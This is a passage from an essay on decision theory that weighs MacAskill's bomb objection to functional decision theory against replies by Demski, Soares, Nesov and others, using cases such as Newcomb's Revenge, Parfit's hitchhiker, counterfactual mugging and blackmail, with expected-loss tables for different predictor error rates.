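Demski agrees that they should have given a precise definition, and he offers one. In his comments on MacAskill's essay, he points out that the one-player game trees he uses to model the bomb case cannot express an unfair problem. Such a tree doesn't specify which theory the player follows, so two players with the same strategy have the same chance of each payoff. If Fiona's copy appears in the tree as a second point where the player chooses, the tree describes a game in which every player faces a copy of herself and loses.

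This clearly answers MacAskill's complaint, at least for one-player problems. Defenders who give this answer must also accept that the bomb case is fair, because Demski's tree represents it.

### Newcomb's Revenge

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes a case called *Newcomb's Revenge* that tests which decision problems count as fair. As in Newcomb's original problem, an agent can take just an opaque box or take both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. But here a demon has tried to detect what she would do in the original problem, and has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she would two-box there and nothing if she would one-box.

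Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. Those who would two-box in the original problem then leave with $1,001,000, while those who would one-box there, as followers of FDT would, leave with $1,000. Schwarz expects FDT's followers to call the case unfair, but he sees no relevant difference between the original problem, where a predictor rewards people for being disposed to one-box, and this one, where a demon rewards them for being disposed to two-box.

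Yudkowsky and Soares had already called almost the same case unfair. In one of their examples, a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. They can say that Newcomb's predictor forecasts the choice the agent is now making, whereas the demon forecasts her choice in a different problem.

That distinction is hard to apply consistently. An agent finds Left empty because of what she would have done if she had found a bomb there, and a hitchhiker is left in the desert because of what he would have done in town. If each situation counts as a separate dilemma, these outcomes also depend on behaviour in another dilemma. To call these outcomes fair, a defender has to treat all the situations that a predictor considers as parts of one dilemma. But then Newcomb's Revenge can be one dilemma too. It has a game tree in which the player chooses first in the Newcomb's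 problem that the demon imagines and then in front of the demon's boxes.

Whether a disposition to one-box pays therefore depends on whom the agent expects to meet. Suppose she will meet either Newcomb's predictor or the demon, both infallible, and cannot tell a real Newcomb's problem from one that the demon is imagining. Being a one-boxer gains her $999,000 if she meets the predictor and costs her $1,000,000 if she meets the demon, so it is the better policy only if the predictor is at least about 0.1% likelier than the demon. An agent who follows UDT could calculate this from her prior, and would two-box if she thought the demon likelier. Newcomb's Revenge therefore shows that one-boxers do better overall only if the world contains more predictors like Newcomb's than like the demon, but it does not refute Demski's claim that an agent who follows UDT does best by her own prior.

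A commenter on Schwarz's post argues that situations like Newcomb's problem arise in everyday life, since people constantly decide whether to trust each other by predicting how the other person will behave, and they rarely reward those they expect to cheat. Schwarz replies that this may depend on too simple a view of what people want. If people cared only about money, such situations might be common, but they also care about other people, their integrity and their reputation.

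The bomb case is fair even if each situation is a separate dilemma. The agent sees a bomb, and the predictor forecast how she would respond to seeing one.

### Putting an agent in front of the bomb

Demski has a different complaint about MacAskill's presentation. He thinks nobody should state a decision problem without "a well-specified way to predictably put agents into that scenario", which he calls a *construction*. To stage the bomb case, an experimenter would have to forecast each agent's response to a bomb and fill the boxes accordingly. An agent who would take Right would then face a bomb almost every time, but it would take about a trillion trillion attempts to put a bomb in front of an agent who would take Left. Demski thinks one should judge agents by how they do across the whole construction, and by that standard the agent who would take Left does better.

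Demski acknowledges that asking for a construction may look like an unprincipled way of rejecting the problem. The demand is principled, but MacAskill's case largely meets it. Once MacAskill specifies what the simulated agent saw, he has described how the predictor fills the boxes and how often it errs. The result is a rare event with a definite probability, and one can still ask what an agent should do when it happens, just as one can ask how a doctor should treat a disease that she will almost certainly never see. Demski could answer that the disease is equally rare however the doctor would treat it, while the bomb is rare only because of how the agent would respond. That difference is real, but it is the same one that divides the two sides over whether to judge by the prior, and asking for a construction does not settle which side is right.

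If the predictor were infallible, an agent who would take Left could never face the bomb. Soares counts it in a decision theory's favour when an attempt to construct a situation where its followers do badly fails in this way. He gives the example of an agent who can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she will need a hospital visit costing $1,000. In his description, she also knows that she takes the $100 if and only if a ray has hit her.

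Under EDT, she reasons that taking the $100 would mean a ray had hit her, which would leave her $900 worse off. She takes the $1, so the description remains true. Under CDT or FDT, she takes the $100 because her choice has no effect on cosmic rays, and the description is false of her. Soares holds that a decision theory is supposed to make bad outcomes impossible, or at least very unlikely, in this way.

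Soares extends the idea to predictors. While a predictor is working out what an agent would do, it does not know which situations are possible for her, so it may imagine her in one that her response would rule out. As he puts it, "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". With an infallible predictor, finding the bomb in Left would be such a situation for an agent ready to take Left.

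MacAskill's predictor can err, however, so there is no contradiction if an agent sees the bomb, takes Left and burns. The predictor was simply wrong. Soares's correspondent suspected that many problems with perfect predictors are self-contradictory, and wanted to work from stated probabilities. In the version MIRI published, Soares replies that the example under discussion also works with a predictor that is right 99% of the time. The same policy can remain best when the predictor is fallible, but it then makes the bad outcome improbable instead of impossible, so someone may still suffer it.

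### Whether the situation is real

Vladimir Nesov, who defends taking Left, thinks the two sides read the problem differently. In a comment on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, he writes that most readers naturally assume that "the described situation is real". People accustomed to UDT instead treat it as something the agent might observe, and take the question to be how she would respond if she did. Whether she ever observes it may depend on her answer.

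Achmiz asked what a thought experiment could be about if its situation is not supposed to be real. Nesov answered with the example of a computer procedure that takes a text as input and returns 0 or 1. Even if nobody ever runs it on the words "green sky", there is a fact about what it would return, and someone could prove that the answer is 0 without running it. In the same way, a predictor can act on a fact about how an agent would respond to a bomb she never sees. Achmiz replied that a procedure nobody runs returns nothing.

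Nesov is right that the procedure has a definite answer. Without facts of this kind, no predictor could forecast a response to a situation and then prevent it. Another commenter gives the example of a program that plays "tit for tat" in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating in the first round and then copying its opponent's previous move. Someone shows it a record of 100 rounds in which it always defected and its opponent always cooperated. The record must be false, because the program would never have played that way, but the program still has a definite response to it, which is to cooperate.

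If the predictor were infallible, a bomb facing an agent who would take Left would be like that false record. But MacAskill's predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times, and then the bomb is real. Nesov says he counts very improbable events as impossible too, since otherwise hardly anything would be impossible. That may be a sensible way to speak when choosing a policy, but MacAskill is asking about an agent to whom the improbable event has happened.

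Nesov's point helps explain why the two sides misunderstand each other. MacAskill could respond by adding the missing premise to his case, but the result depends on how he adds it. If the agent learns that the situation is real, FDT still recommends Left, because it treats this as one more observation and keeps her prior probabilities. If her prior itself makes the bomb certain whatever she would do, FDT recommends Right, but then the bomb no longer depends on a prediction of her choice. The objection needs a situation that is real even though her policy made it very unlikely.

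### The note and the glitter bomb

The note in MacAskill's case causes a separate difficulty. The agent reads in it that the predictor forecast Right. If her choice depends on the note's contents, the predictor has to know which note she will read before it can forecast her choice, but it also has to forecast her choice before it can write the note. A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* called the case circular for this reason.

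How much this matters depends on the agent. Suppose the predictor must leave a note announcing either Left or Right, and that it puts a bomb in Left only if the note announces Right. The agent's four policies then give these results:

| If the note announces Left | If the note announces Right | Which note would come true |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Take Left | Left |
| Take Right | Take Right | Right |
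| Take Left | Take Right | Either |
| Take Right | Take Left | Neither |

If the agent would always take the same box, the predictor can find the correct note by considering both. If she would take Left unless there is a bomb, either note would come true, and MacAskill does not say which one the predictor would write. If she would take Right unless there is a bomb, both notes would be wrong, so a predictor who had to announce its forecasts could not reliably predict her choice.

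MacAskill also does not say when the predictor leaves a note. A commenter on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* pointed out that an agent who might see either a note or none has at least eight policies to compare, and cannot compare them without knowing when notes appear. Suppose the simulated agent saw a bomb but no note, and the predictor adds a note whenever it plants a real bomb. The agent could plan to take Left if she saw only a bomb, and Right if she saw a bomb and a note. The predictor would almost always forecast Left and leave the box empty. It would err once in a trillion trillion times, and she would then see the note, take Right and pay $100. She would expect to lose $10⁻²², compared with $10⁻¹⁸ if she always took Left. FDT therefore recommends Right when she sees this note.

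MacAskill does not need the note, since the agent can see the bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (July 2026) leaves it out of its rewritten case. The circle disappears because Omega forecasts only how the agent would respond to a bomb in Left, and does not have to know what she will see. This holds even for an agent who would take Right unless there is a bomb. Omega correctly forecasts that she would take Left if she saw a bomb, so it leaves the box empty. She then takes Right, but Omega made no forecast about that.

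In the rewritten case, Omega's failure rate is one in a trillion trillion "in this situation". This has to mean the proportion of forecasts that are wrong, not the proportion of bombs planted by mistake, because if everyone always took Left, every bomb would be a mistake.

Replacing the $100 charge with a glitter bomb also removes an oddity in the original case. The last person in the universe has nobody to pay and nothing to buy, so she might not mind losing $100. If she did not, FDT too would recommend Right, because Left would carry a tiny risk of burning and no benefit. She would mind hours of cleaning even though she is alone, so the revised case gives FDT a clear reason to recommend Left, and the objection remains.

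### Predictors of hypothetical behaviour

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, also from July 2026, draws a broader conclusion from the note. It distinguishes a "straight" predictor, who forecasts what will happen and does not visibly change the situation in response, from a "counterfactual" one, who forecasts what an agent would do in a situation that may never arise. Newcomb's original problem needs only a straight predictor, while the transparent-box version and Parfit's hitchhiker need a counterfactual one.

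According to the post, a straight predictor could not leave an informative note in the bomb case. The simulated agent has to see the same note as the real one, so the predictor must write it before running the simulation. But the predictor decides whether to plant the bomb only after the simulation, so it cannot report that decision in the note. An informative note therefore requires a counterfactual predictor, which imagines the agent facing both the note and the bomb, and leaves them only if she would take Right. This seems correct. Even a predictor that tried different notes until one came true would have to consider how the agent would respond to notes it then discarded.

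The post argues that a predictor of this kind is another player in a game, because it follows a rule and one can always describe the rule as serving some goal. The post therefore compares the predictor to a ransomware extortionist that attacks only companies it expects to pay. If a payment earns the extortionist $100 and a refusal costs it $900 in wasted effort and trouble with the police, it profits on average from attacking any company that is more than 90% likely to pay. On this view, the agent who burns played a good strategy and was unlucky.

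Describing the case as a game makes the predictor's rule less mysterious, but it does not show that the agent should take Left. If a strategy has to be subgame-optimal, a company that will never face another attack should pay once the extortionist has locked its data. The author acknowledges that this is an old dispute in game theory and does not think the word "rational" settles whether to judge the policy or the choice it leads to in the unlucky case.

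The post's brief summary of the bomb case also wrongly says that the predictor plants the bomb after forecasting Left. MacAskill's predictor plants it after forecasting Right. Taken literally, the summary describes a case in which CDT, EDT and FDT all tell the agent to avoid the bomb. An agent who would take Left even on seeing a bomb would almost always find one there and burn, while one who would take Left only if it had no bomb would almost always find it empty, with an expected loss of only $10⁻²². The ransomware comparison uses MacAskill's rule, so the error does not affect the post's argument.

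### A fine instead of a bomb

*Pragmatic FDT* also objects to thought experiments in which one payoff is vastly larger than the other, because they tempt people to choose the safe option out of fear. This resembles the complaint of the commenter who compared the bomb to a button that pays $100 and carries a minute risk of burning to death.

Fear and tiny probabilities could distort people's judgement in different ways. Someone who reasons badly about tiny probabilities may wrongly reject the policy of always taking Left, because burning is only a remote risk before she looks. Bad reasoning about tiny probabilities cannot explain why she would take Right once she sees the bomb, since by then she is certain that Left would kill her. Fear of burning could affect her judgement both before and after she looks.

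To remove both influences, one can replace the bomb with a $1,000 fine, as the commenter suggests, and let the predictor err once in 100 times. The expected losses are:

| What Left may contain | Error rate | Always Left | Left unless it holds the bomb or fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bomb | One in a trillion trillion | $10⁻¹⁸ | Almost $100 |
| A $1,000 fine | One in a trillion trillion | $10⁻²¹ | Almost $100 |
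| A $1,000 fine | One in 100 | $10 | $99 |

FDT recommends Left in all three. In the last version, if 100 agents always take Left, about one of them pays $1,000 and the others pay nothing. If 100 agents take Left unless it holds the fine, about 99 of them pay $100 each, for a total of $9,900.

With these stakes, the agent who takes Left on seeing the fine looks more stubborn than mad. They also make it harder to defend MacAskill's claim that FDT's verdict is much less plausible than the worst verdicts of its rivals. The unlucky follower of FDT loses $900 more than she had to. In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer can expect $979,000 less than a one-boxer, although a causal decision theorist would not consider two-boxing a mistake.

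But Guaranteed Payoffs still forbids Left. People who accepted the rule only because the agent burns have less reason to accept it now, while those who think it irrational to give up $900 for nothing have the same objection as before. Because one in every 100 agents who always take Left will now face the fine, a defender of functional decision theory can no longer say that an agent who faces it would practically never exist.

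## How often the predictor errs, and whether to believe the setup

The predictor's error rate can affect what FDT recommends but not what the critics recommend, because they compare only burning with paying $100. Under FDT, always taking Left is better than taking it only when it has no bomb if the error rate is below 100/(*D* + 100), where *D* is the agent's loss in dollars if she takes Left when it holds the bomb.

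| Harm in Left | FDT recommends Left if the predictor errs less than |
|---|---|
| A $120 fine | 45% of the time |
| A $1,000 fine | 9% of the time |
| A $9,900 fine | Once in 100 times |
| Death, valued at $1 million | About once in 10,000 times |
| Death, valued at $10 million | About once in 100,000 times |

If the predictor errs once in 100 times, an agent who follows FDT would therefore risk a fine of just under $9,900 but not a fatal bomb. Even if she values her life at a more realistic $10 million, an error rate of one in a million would be low enough for MacAskill's argument.

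One commenter on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* tested the theory against this kind of threshold. Valuing life at $1 million, the commenter found that the two options were equally good at about one error in 100,000. The policy comparison gives one in 10,000, because an agent who always takes Left saves the $100 almost every time, whereas the commenter gave that saving a weight of only one in ten. The commenter accepted that the answer depended on the error rate, and would have changed it for a predictor that was wrong one time in ten.

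Critics can make this dependence look strange, because the bomb is equally deadly whatever the predictor's error rate. Suppose an agent who values her life at $10 million sees a bomb in Left. If the predictor errs once in 90,000 times, always taking Left has an expected cost of $111, so under FDT she should pay the $100. If it errs once in 110,000 times, the expected cost is $91, so under FDT she should take the bomb.

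MacAskill's related objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* is that FDT can abruptly change its recommendation as a physical process gradually comes to resemble a predictor. Vaniver replies that decisions are often discontinuous. As one hotel's price rises, a traveller should at some point switch to another. That is a good answer to a complaint about abruptness alone, but the traveller loses almost nothing by choosing the wrong hotel when the prices are nearly equal. Near the threshold in the bomb case, the two policies are nearly equally good in advance, but once the agent sees the bomb, one act costs her almost $10 million more than the other.

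### A predictor that never errs

If the error rate is exactly zero, always taking Left costs nothing and never leads to burning, so even an agent who gives burning infinite weight should adopt the policy. But the predictor then puts a bomb in Left only for people who will take Right, so nobody who faces a bomb will ever do what FDT recommends, which is to take Left anyway.

The instruction "if there is a bomb, take Left" is still useful as part of a policy, because adopting that policy keeps the bomb away. However, someone already looking at a bomb is certain not to follow it. MacAskill could still call it bad advice, but he could no longer point to anyone it harms.

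Taking Left remains physically possible even if the predictor is perfectly accurate. Achmiz asked what would happen if a cosmic ray struck the brain of an agent reaching for Right and made her grab Left instead. She would burn, and the predictor would have been wrong. Assuming that the predictor never errs therefore means assuming that no such ray makes an agent take Left when the predictor has predicted Right.

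In the same discussion, the post's author defended Left as the correct decision but also said that, if faced with the bomb, he would take Right, "not as a decision, per se, but as a logical consequence". Achmiz called this contradictory. With a perfect predictor the two claims are compatible, because the first is about which policy is best and the second is about what anyone facing a bomb will do. With MacAskill's predictor the second claim is false, because an agent who would take Left can still face the bomb, and she then takes Left.

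In a comment on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, Soares tries to extend the answer for a perfect predictor to a fallible one. He divides MacAskill's problem into two games and has the agent make one choice that applies to both. In the first, which has a probability of two in a trillion trillion, the predictor is stumped and guesses at random. Soares agrees that she should avoid the bomb in this game. In the second, the predictor is accurate, so if she sees a bomb and takes it, she shows that the problem's description was false, which Soares blames on whoever described the problem.

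He compares the choice to a game in which a die roll that the player cannot see selects one of three sets of payoffs, each with the same probability:

| Selected game | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowball | $5 | $4 | $0 |
| Highball | $0 | $4 | $5 |
| Extremeball | $5 | $4 | $5 |
| Average | $3.33 | $4 | $3.33 |

Middle is not the best choice in any one game, but it is the best choice for a player who doesn't know which game she is in. Soares thinks criticising someone for taking the bomb is like telling this player afterwards that she should have chosen Low.

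Achmiz replied, correctly, that the agent facing the bomb does know which game she is in. If an agent who always takes Left sees a real bomb, the predictor cannot have been accurate, so she can infer that it was stumped, and Soares has already agreed that she should avoid the bomb in that game. To defend taking Left, he must also claim that she should choose as if she had not made this inference. The three-payoff game does not support that claim, because its player has no evidence from which to make such an inference.

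Soares also doubts that an agent should act very differently when something has a one in a trillion trillion chance of happening than when it is logically impossible, partly because nobody can be that certain of a logical fact. This is persuasive as a point about choosing policies, since the expected loss from always taking Left falls smoothly to zero as the error rate does.

### What the failure rate measures

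MacAskill gives the predictor a failure rate of one in a trillion trillion but doesn't say whose choices the figure covers. A commenter on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* says it could be an estimate from a huge number of past predictions, a theoretical average over some assumed mix of agents, or an upper limit that holds for every agent. To apply FDT, we need to know how often the predictor is wrong about people who would take Left, and we might learn little about them from an average.

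Let *f* be the share of people who would take Left on seeing a bomb. Let *e*ₗ be the predictor's error rate for these people and *e*ᵣ its error rate for everyone else. Then

average error rate = *f* × *e*ₗ + (1 − *f*) × *e*ᵣ.

Always taking Left has an expected cost of *e*ₗ × *D*, and taking Left unless there is a bomb has an expected cost of 100 × (1 − *e*ᵣ). If *f* is tiny, the predictor's average accuracy can be excellent even if *e*ₗ is 1.

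Suppose that Left may hold a $1,000 fine and that only ten of 10,000 people would take Left on seeing the fine. One predictor forecasts Right for everyone and puts the fine in every Left box. It is wrong only about the ten who would take Left, so its failure rate is one in 1,000. A second predictor has the same failure rate but is equally accurate about people who would take Left and people who would take Right.

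| Predictor | Always Left | Left unless it holds the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate about everyone | $1 | $99.90 |
| Forecasts Right for everyone | $1,000 | $100 |

FDT recommends Left with the equally accurate predictor and Right with the lazy one. An agent who knows only the failure rate cannot tell which predictor she faces.

Very few people would presumably take Left when the bomb is fatal, so a predictor could build an impressive record by always predicting Right. The commenter argues that the agent therefore knows almost nothing about how well the predictor anticipates people who would harm themselves. The commenter also argues that FDT recommends Right in the case as written.

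This goes too far if the figure is a true average over everyone. The average is at least *f* × *e*ₗ, so *e*ₗ cannot exceed the average divided by *f*. If one person in a million would take Left, an average of one in a trillion trillion means the predictor errs about such people at most once in a million trillion times. If the agent's life is valued at $10 million, the average leaves FDT's verdict in doubt only if fewer than about one person in ten billion billion would take Left. The commenter's argument is stronger for more ordinary failure rates, or if the figure comes from a sample that contained no one who would take Left.

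A predictor's record can also look good because people make its forecasts come true. Another commenter on the same post imagines a population of "ObeyBots", which always do whatever the predictor has forecast, even if it kills them. A random number generator could predict them perfectly. In the bomb case, ordinary cautious people have the same effect. If a supposed predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to plant each bomb, and everyone takes Right when there is a bomb and Left when there is not, every forecast will appear correct.

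In that record, half the people would have found a bomb and taken Right, and half would have found Left empty and taken it. A genuine predictor would produce the same record if half the population would always take Left. Telling the two apart would require knowing how the people who found Left empty would have responded to a bomb. Achmiz similarly asked how observers of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes could distinguish a perfect predictor from people who take one box when they see the million and both when they don't.

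A critic can remove the ambiguity by stipulating that the failure rate applies to each agent, whatever her policy. This fits MacAskill's description, since a simulation that reproduces someone's deliberation should work equally well whether she would take Left or Right. FDT then recommends Left, if the agent believes the stipulation.

### Doubting the predictor

An agent who would take Left has reason to doubt the setup. Her chance of seeing a bomb was supposed to be one in a trillion trillion, and almost any other explanation for the bomb is more likely than such a rare error by the predictor. A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* writes, "It is more probable that you are misinformed about the predictor", and concludes that she should take Right. Achmiz agrees. He thinks she should trust her senses first, because she can see the bomb but has only heard about the predictor's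 record.

To make this reasoning exact, let *q* be her prior probability that the predictor is faulty and plants the bomb at random half the time, whatever she would do. A working predictor behaves as MacAskill describes. If she would take Left, the probability of a faulty predictor and a bomb is *q*/2, and the probability of a working predictor and a bomb is (1 − *q*) × 10⁻²⁴. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that the predictor is faulty once she has seen the bomb.

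For the policies, always taking Left costs about *q*/2 × *D*, because she burns if the faulty predictor happens to plant a bomb. Taking Left unless there is a bomb costs about $100, because a working predictor almost always makes her pay. With her life valued at $10 million, the results are:

| Prior probability of a fault | Odds of a fault after seeing the bomb | Always Left | Left unless there is a bomb |
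|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 5 × 10¹⁷ to 1 | $5 | About $100 |
| One in 10,000 | 5 × 10¹⁹ to 1 | $500 | About $100 |

FDT recommends Left in the first row and Right in the second, and the recommendation changes at a prior of about one in 50,000. In both rows, seeing the bomb makes the agent practically certain that the predictor is faulty, so that certainty cannot explain the difference. Under FDT, only her doubts before she looked affect the decision, by raising the effective error rate from one in a trillion trillion to about *q*/2.

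The two commenters' argument therefore has less force against FDT than it seems to. An FDT agent takes Right only if a fault in the predictor was likely enough beforehand. Becoming convinced later that the predictor is faulty doesn't give her a reason to take Right.

The first row also makes the critics' objection harder to answer. Defenders usually say that the agent should treat the bomb's presence as depending on how she would respond to it. Here, given her evidence, the odds are 5 × 10¹⁷ to 1 that the bomb was planted at random and would have been there whatever her policy. Yet under FDT she should still take Left. A defender can say only that a policy of taking Left would have saved her $100 in the far more likely event that the predictor worked.

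An agent who would take Right, by contrast, becomes slightly more confident in the predictor when she sees the bomb. A working predictor almost always shows her a bomb, while a faulty one does so only half the time, so her probability of a fault falls from one in a million to about one in two million.

If an agent who would take Left fully trusts the predictor but sees a bomb in Left, she should think that she has misperceived an empty box. This is why the near-certain version of Guaranteed Payoffs did not apply with MacAskill's numbers. It can apply if she has even a small prior doubt about the predictor. Suppose she would mistake an empty box for one with a bomb one time in a billion, and the prior probability that the predictor is faulty is one in a million. The bomb she sees is then real with a probability of about 0.998, which is high enough for the near-certain rule to forbid Left,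 while FDT still recommends it.

Soares writes that in real life the agent should "spare no expense" in looking for evidence that the predictor has malfunctioned, and he expects that she would find some. Suppose that a fault always lights a warning lamp, and that a working predictor predicts what she would do if she saw a bomb with the lamp off. She can then plan to take Left unless she sees both a bomb and the lit lamp. If the prior probability of a fault is one in a million, this plan has an expected cost of about a two-hundredth of a cent, compared with $5 for always taking Left. FDT recommends the plan, so if she sees a bomb and the lamp is lit, she takes Right and lives. The hard case is the one where she knows that a fault is overwhelmingly likely but the bomb is her only sign of it.

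### How much a remote case can show

Critics can reply that this doubt is irrelevant, because whoever designs a thought experiment decides what the agent believes. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied says that anyone who met this situation in real life should rethink her assumptions and wonder whether she had gone mad, but that a hypothetical problem fixes her beliefs. This reply is fair, since defenders of FDT rely on the same convention when they ask people to imagine Newcomb's predictor.

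However, fixing her beliefs in this way also makes FDT recommend a fatal box. No realistic evidence could justify so much trust in a predictor. If an agent values her life at $10 million, FDT recommends Left only when the predictor errs on fewer than about one in 100,000 of the people who would take Left. To establish that with 95% confidence, the predictor would have to forecast about 300,000 such people without a mistake. Establishing MacAskill's figure would take about three trillion trillion people, some 30 trillion times as many as have ever lived. An agent with ordinary doubts about such claims would therefore take Right under FDT too. The theory is unlikely to lead a real person to choose the bomb, although MacAskill can still say that it gives the wrong answer in the case he described.

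Bentham's Bulldog argues that one wrong answer refutes a decision theory, however rare the case. In a reply to readers, the blogger distinguishes a wrong answer from a case in which following the theory turns out badly. Utilitarianism would be false if it gave the wrong answer about what to do in a single situation, but not if being a utilitarian had bad results in some situation.

The logic is sound, but it requires confidence that Left is the wrong answer, and people have good reason to distrust their reactions to this case. Its probabilities are far outside anyone's experience. If someone who always takes Left had faced the predictor once every second since the Big Bang, the chance of even one bomb would be about one in two million. People also find it hard to stop doubting a claim just because it is a premise of a thought experiment. A reader who is told to trust the predictor completely,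 but who privately leaves a one in 10,000 chance that it is faulty, will judge that the agent should take Right. FDT also recommends Right to an agent with the same doubt, so this reader's reaction is no evidence against the theory.

This explanation works less well when the stakes are lower. If a $1,000 fine replaces the bomb, FDT recommends Left as long as the agent's initial suspicion that the predictor was faulty was below about 18%. A reader's unstated doubts are unlikely to be that large. Someone who still thinks it foolish to take Left and pay $1,000 when Right costs $100 is disagreeing with FDT about the case as described. That judgement deserves more weight than a reaction to the fatal bomb, though many people will hold it less firmly.

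The two sides' examples also differ in how remote they are. In Newcomb's original problem, one-boxing has the higher expected value under FDT if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, and a perceptive acquaintance might manage that. If death is valued as a $10 million loss, taking the bomb has the higher expected value only if the predictor is right more than 99.999% of the time. We can therefore reasonably be more confident about whether to one-box than about whether to take the bomb.

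## Other cases in which an agent knowingly accepts a loss

Defenders of FDT argue against Guaranteed Payoffs using cases with milder losses than burning to death. Many people would give up $1,000 for the sake of a policy, though few would burn to death for one. In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Stuart Armstrong points out that the traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker also breaks the rule, because he pays his driver even though he is certain he would be better off keeping the money. If he is right to pay, the rule is false, and the fact that FDT breaks it cannot refute FDT.

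This parity argument removes a premise from MacAskill's objection, but it does not show that the agent should take the bomb. A critic could give up the general rule and still hold that Left is the wrong answer. A defender of Left who relies on parity must also show that taking Left resembles paying the driver in every respect that matters.

### The hitchhiker in the city

Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 1986 work by the philosopher Derek Parfit as the source of the case. A man is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take him to the city if he agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She cannot make him pay once they arrive, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether he is lying. Being left to die would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000. She takes him to the city, and he must decide whether to pay.

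He is now certain that he is safe, that paying will cost him $1,000 and that keeping the money will cost him nothing. Guaranteed Payoffs, CDT and EDT all tell him to keep it. But a man who follows CDT or EDT and can foresee this cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver almost always leaves him behind. FDT compares the two policies as they stood before she judged his honesty:

- If he would pay, his expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990.
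- If he would refuse, it is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

Under FDT he should therefore pay. Paying is the better policy if the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time, so her judgment only has to be slightly better than chance.

Yudkowsky and Soares notice that some philosophers would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker but take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem, although the two problems have the same structure. They suggest that this is because the first problem brings to mind death in the desert and the second brings to mind money left on the table. The hitchhiker's choice also has moral overtones, they suggest, because refusing to pay would betray someone who saved his life. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust. This is reasonable, but it also applies to the intuition that the hitchhiker should pay, which the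 parity argument needs.

### Paying after a coin toss

Being someone who pays saves the hitchhiker's life. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) describes a case in which the agent who pays has received no such benefit. Omega, a predictor known to be honest, tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin and the coin landed tails, then asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would hand over the $100 on tails. She had never heard of this game before and will never meet Omega again.

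She is certain that paying will cost her $100 and bring her nothing. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, she should refuse under CDT and EDT but pay under UDT. She should also pay under FDT. Before the toss, an agent who would pay could expect 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, compared with nothing for one who would refuse.

According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky has argued that most people would agree to pay if Omega made such offers regularly. But if the offers are repeated, paying today could improve the agent's chances of winning next time, which is an ordinary causal reason to pay that Nesov excluded.

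A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* compared the problem to a more familiar case. A company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two tickets remain. The agent is out, so her neighbour Bob buys one for her. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100. Another reader thought she owed it to him. A third objected that she wants to protect her friendship with Bob and have him do such favours again. Bob has also spent $100 on her behalf, which Omega has not. The case is therefore better evidence about debts to friends than about whether to pay Omega.

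Vaniver's coin bet lies between the two. The agent collects $2 for a win only if the predictor forecast that she would pay $1 after a loss. Under CDT and EDT, she should keep the dollar once she has lost. Under FDT, what she should do depends on the predictor's accuracy, *a*. An agent who would pay can expect *a* − 0.5 dollars from the bet, and one who would refuse can expect 1 − *a*, so paying is better if the predictor is right more than 75% of the time. At 90% accuracy, a policy of paying is worth 40 cents and a policy of refusing is worth 10 cents. Vaniver thinks a loser who refuses to pay fails to cooperate with herself across the two ways the coin could have landed.

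Another commenter on MacAskill's essay gives an example from court. An innocent person does better by saying she is innocent than by refusing to answer. But if she always answers when she is innocent, her silence when she is guilty will amount to a confession. If she also dislikes lying, she may do best to refuse in both situations, accepting some suspicion when she is innocent so that her silence would not give her away if she were guilty. This policy is sensible if she expects more questions, but if she will only ever face one, it raises the same difficulty as Omega's request.

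### Refusing a blackmailer

In Schwarz's blackmail case, a man has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it became public, and he can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible. The victim is certain that nothing similar will happen to him again, so refusing would not deter anyone. CDT and EDT recommend paying, while FDT recommends refusing and being ruined, because people who would refuse are rarely threatened. Schwarz calls FDT's recommendation insane.

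The arithmetic is the same as in the bomb case, with $1 in place of $100. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer errs less than about once in a million cases. Bentham's Bulldog uses a demand of $100, which makes the limit about once in 10,000.

A reader of Schwarz's post drew his attention to the reply that the victim may be only a hypothetical version of himself, whose response determines whether the blackmail ever takes place. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. The reply resembles the argument that the agent facing the bomb may be a simulation, but it is weaker, because there need not be a second person who experiences the threat.

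Schwarz also rejects judging a decision theory by how its followers do on average across a population. He would rather compare how well theories do in a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. By that standard, a selfish follower of CDT generally does better than a selfish follower of FDT, since the person who pays $1 loses less than the person who is ruined. He admits he cannot prove that his test is better.

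### What the policy has brought the agent

In all these cases, the agent would have wanted in advance to be someone who accepts the loss, but is now certain that accepting it will bring no further benefit. The same is true of the sleeper described earlier, whom a predictor woke only because it predicted she would cut off her leg thirty years later.

| Case | What the policy was meant to bring | Received? | Prior probability of that benefit | Cost of keeping to the policy now |
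|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker | Rescue | Yes | 0.99 | $1,000 |
| Sleeper | Waking up | Yes | 0.999 | A leg |
| Coin bet | $2 | No | 1/2 | $1 |
| Counterfactual mugging | $10,000 | No | 1/2 | $100 |
| Blackmail | No threat, saving $1 | No | Almost 1 | Ruin, less $1 |
| Bomb | An empty Left box, saving $100 | No | 1 − 10⁻²⁴ | Her life, less $100 |

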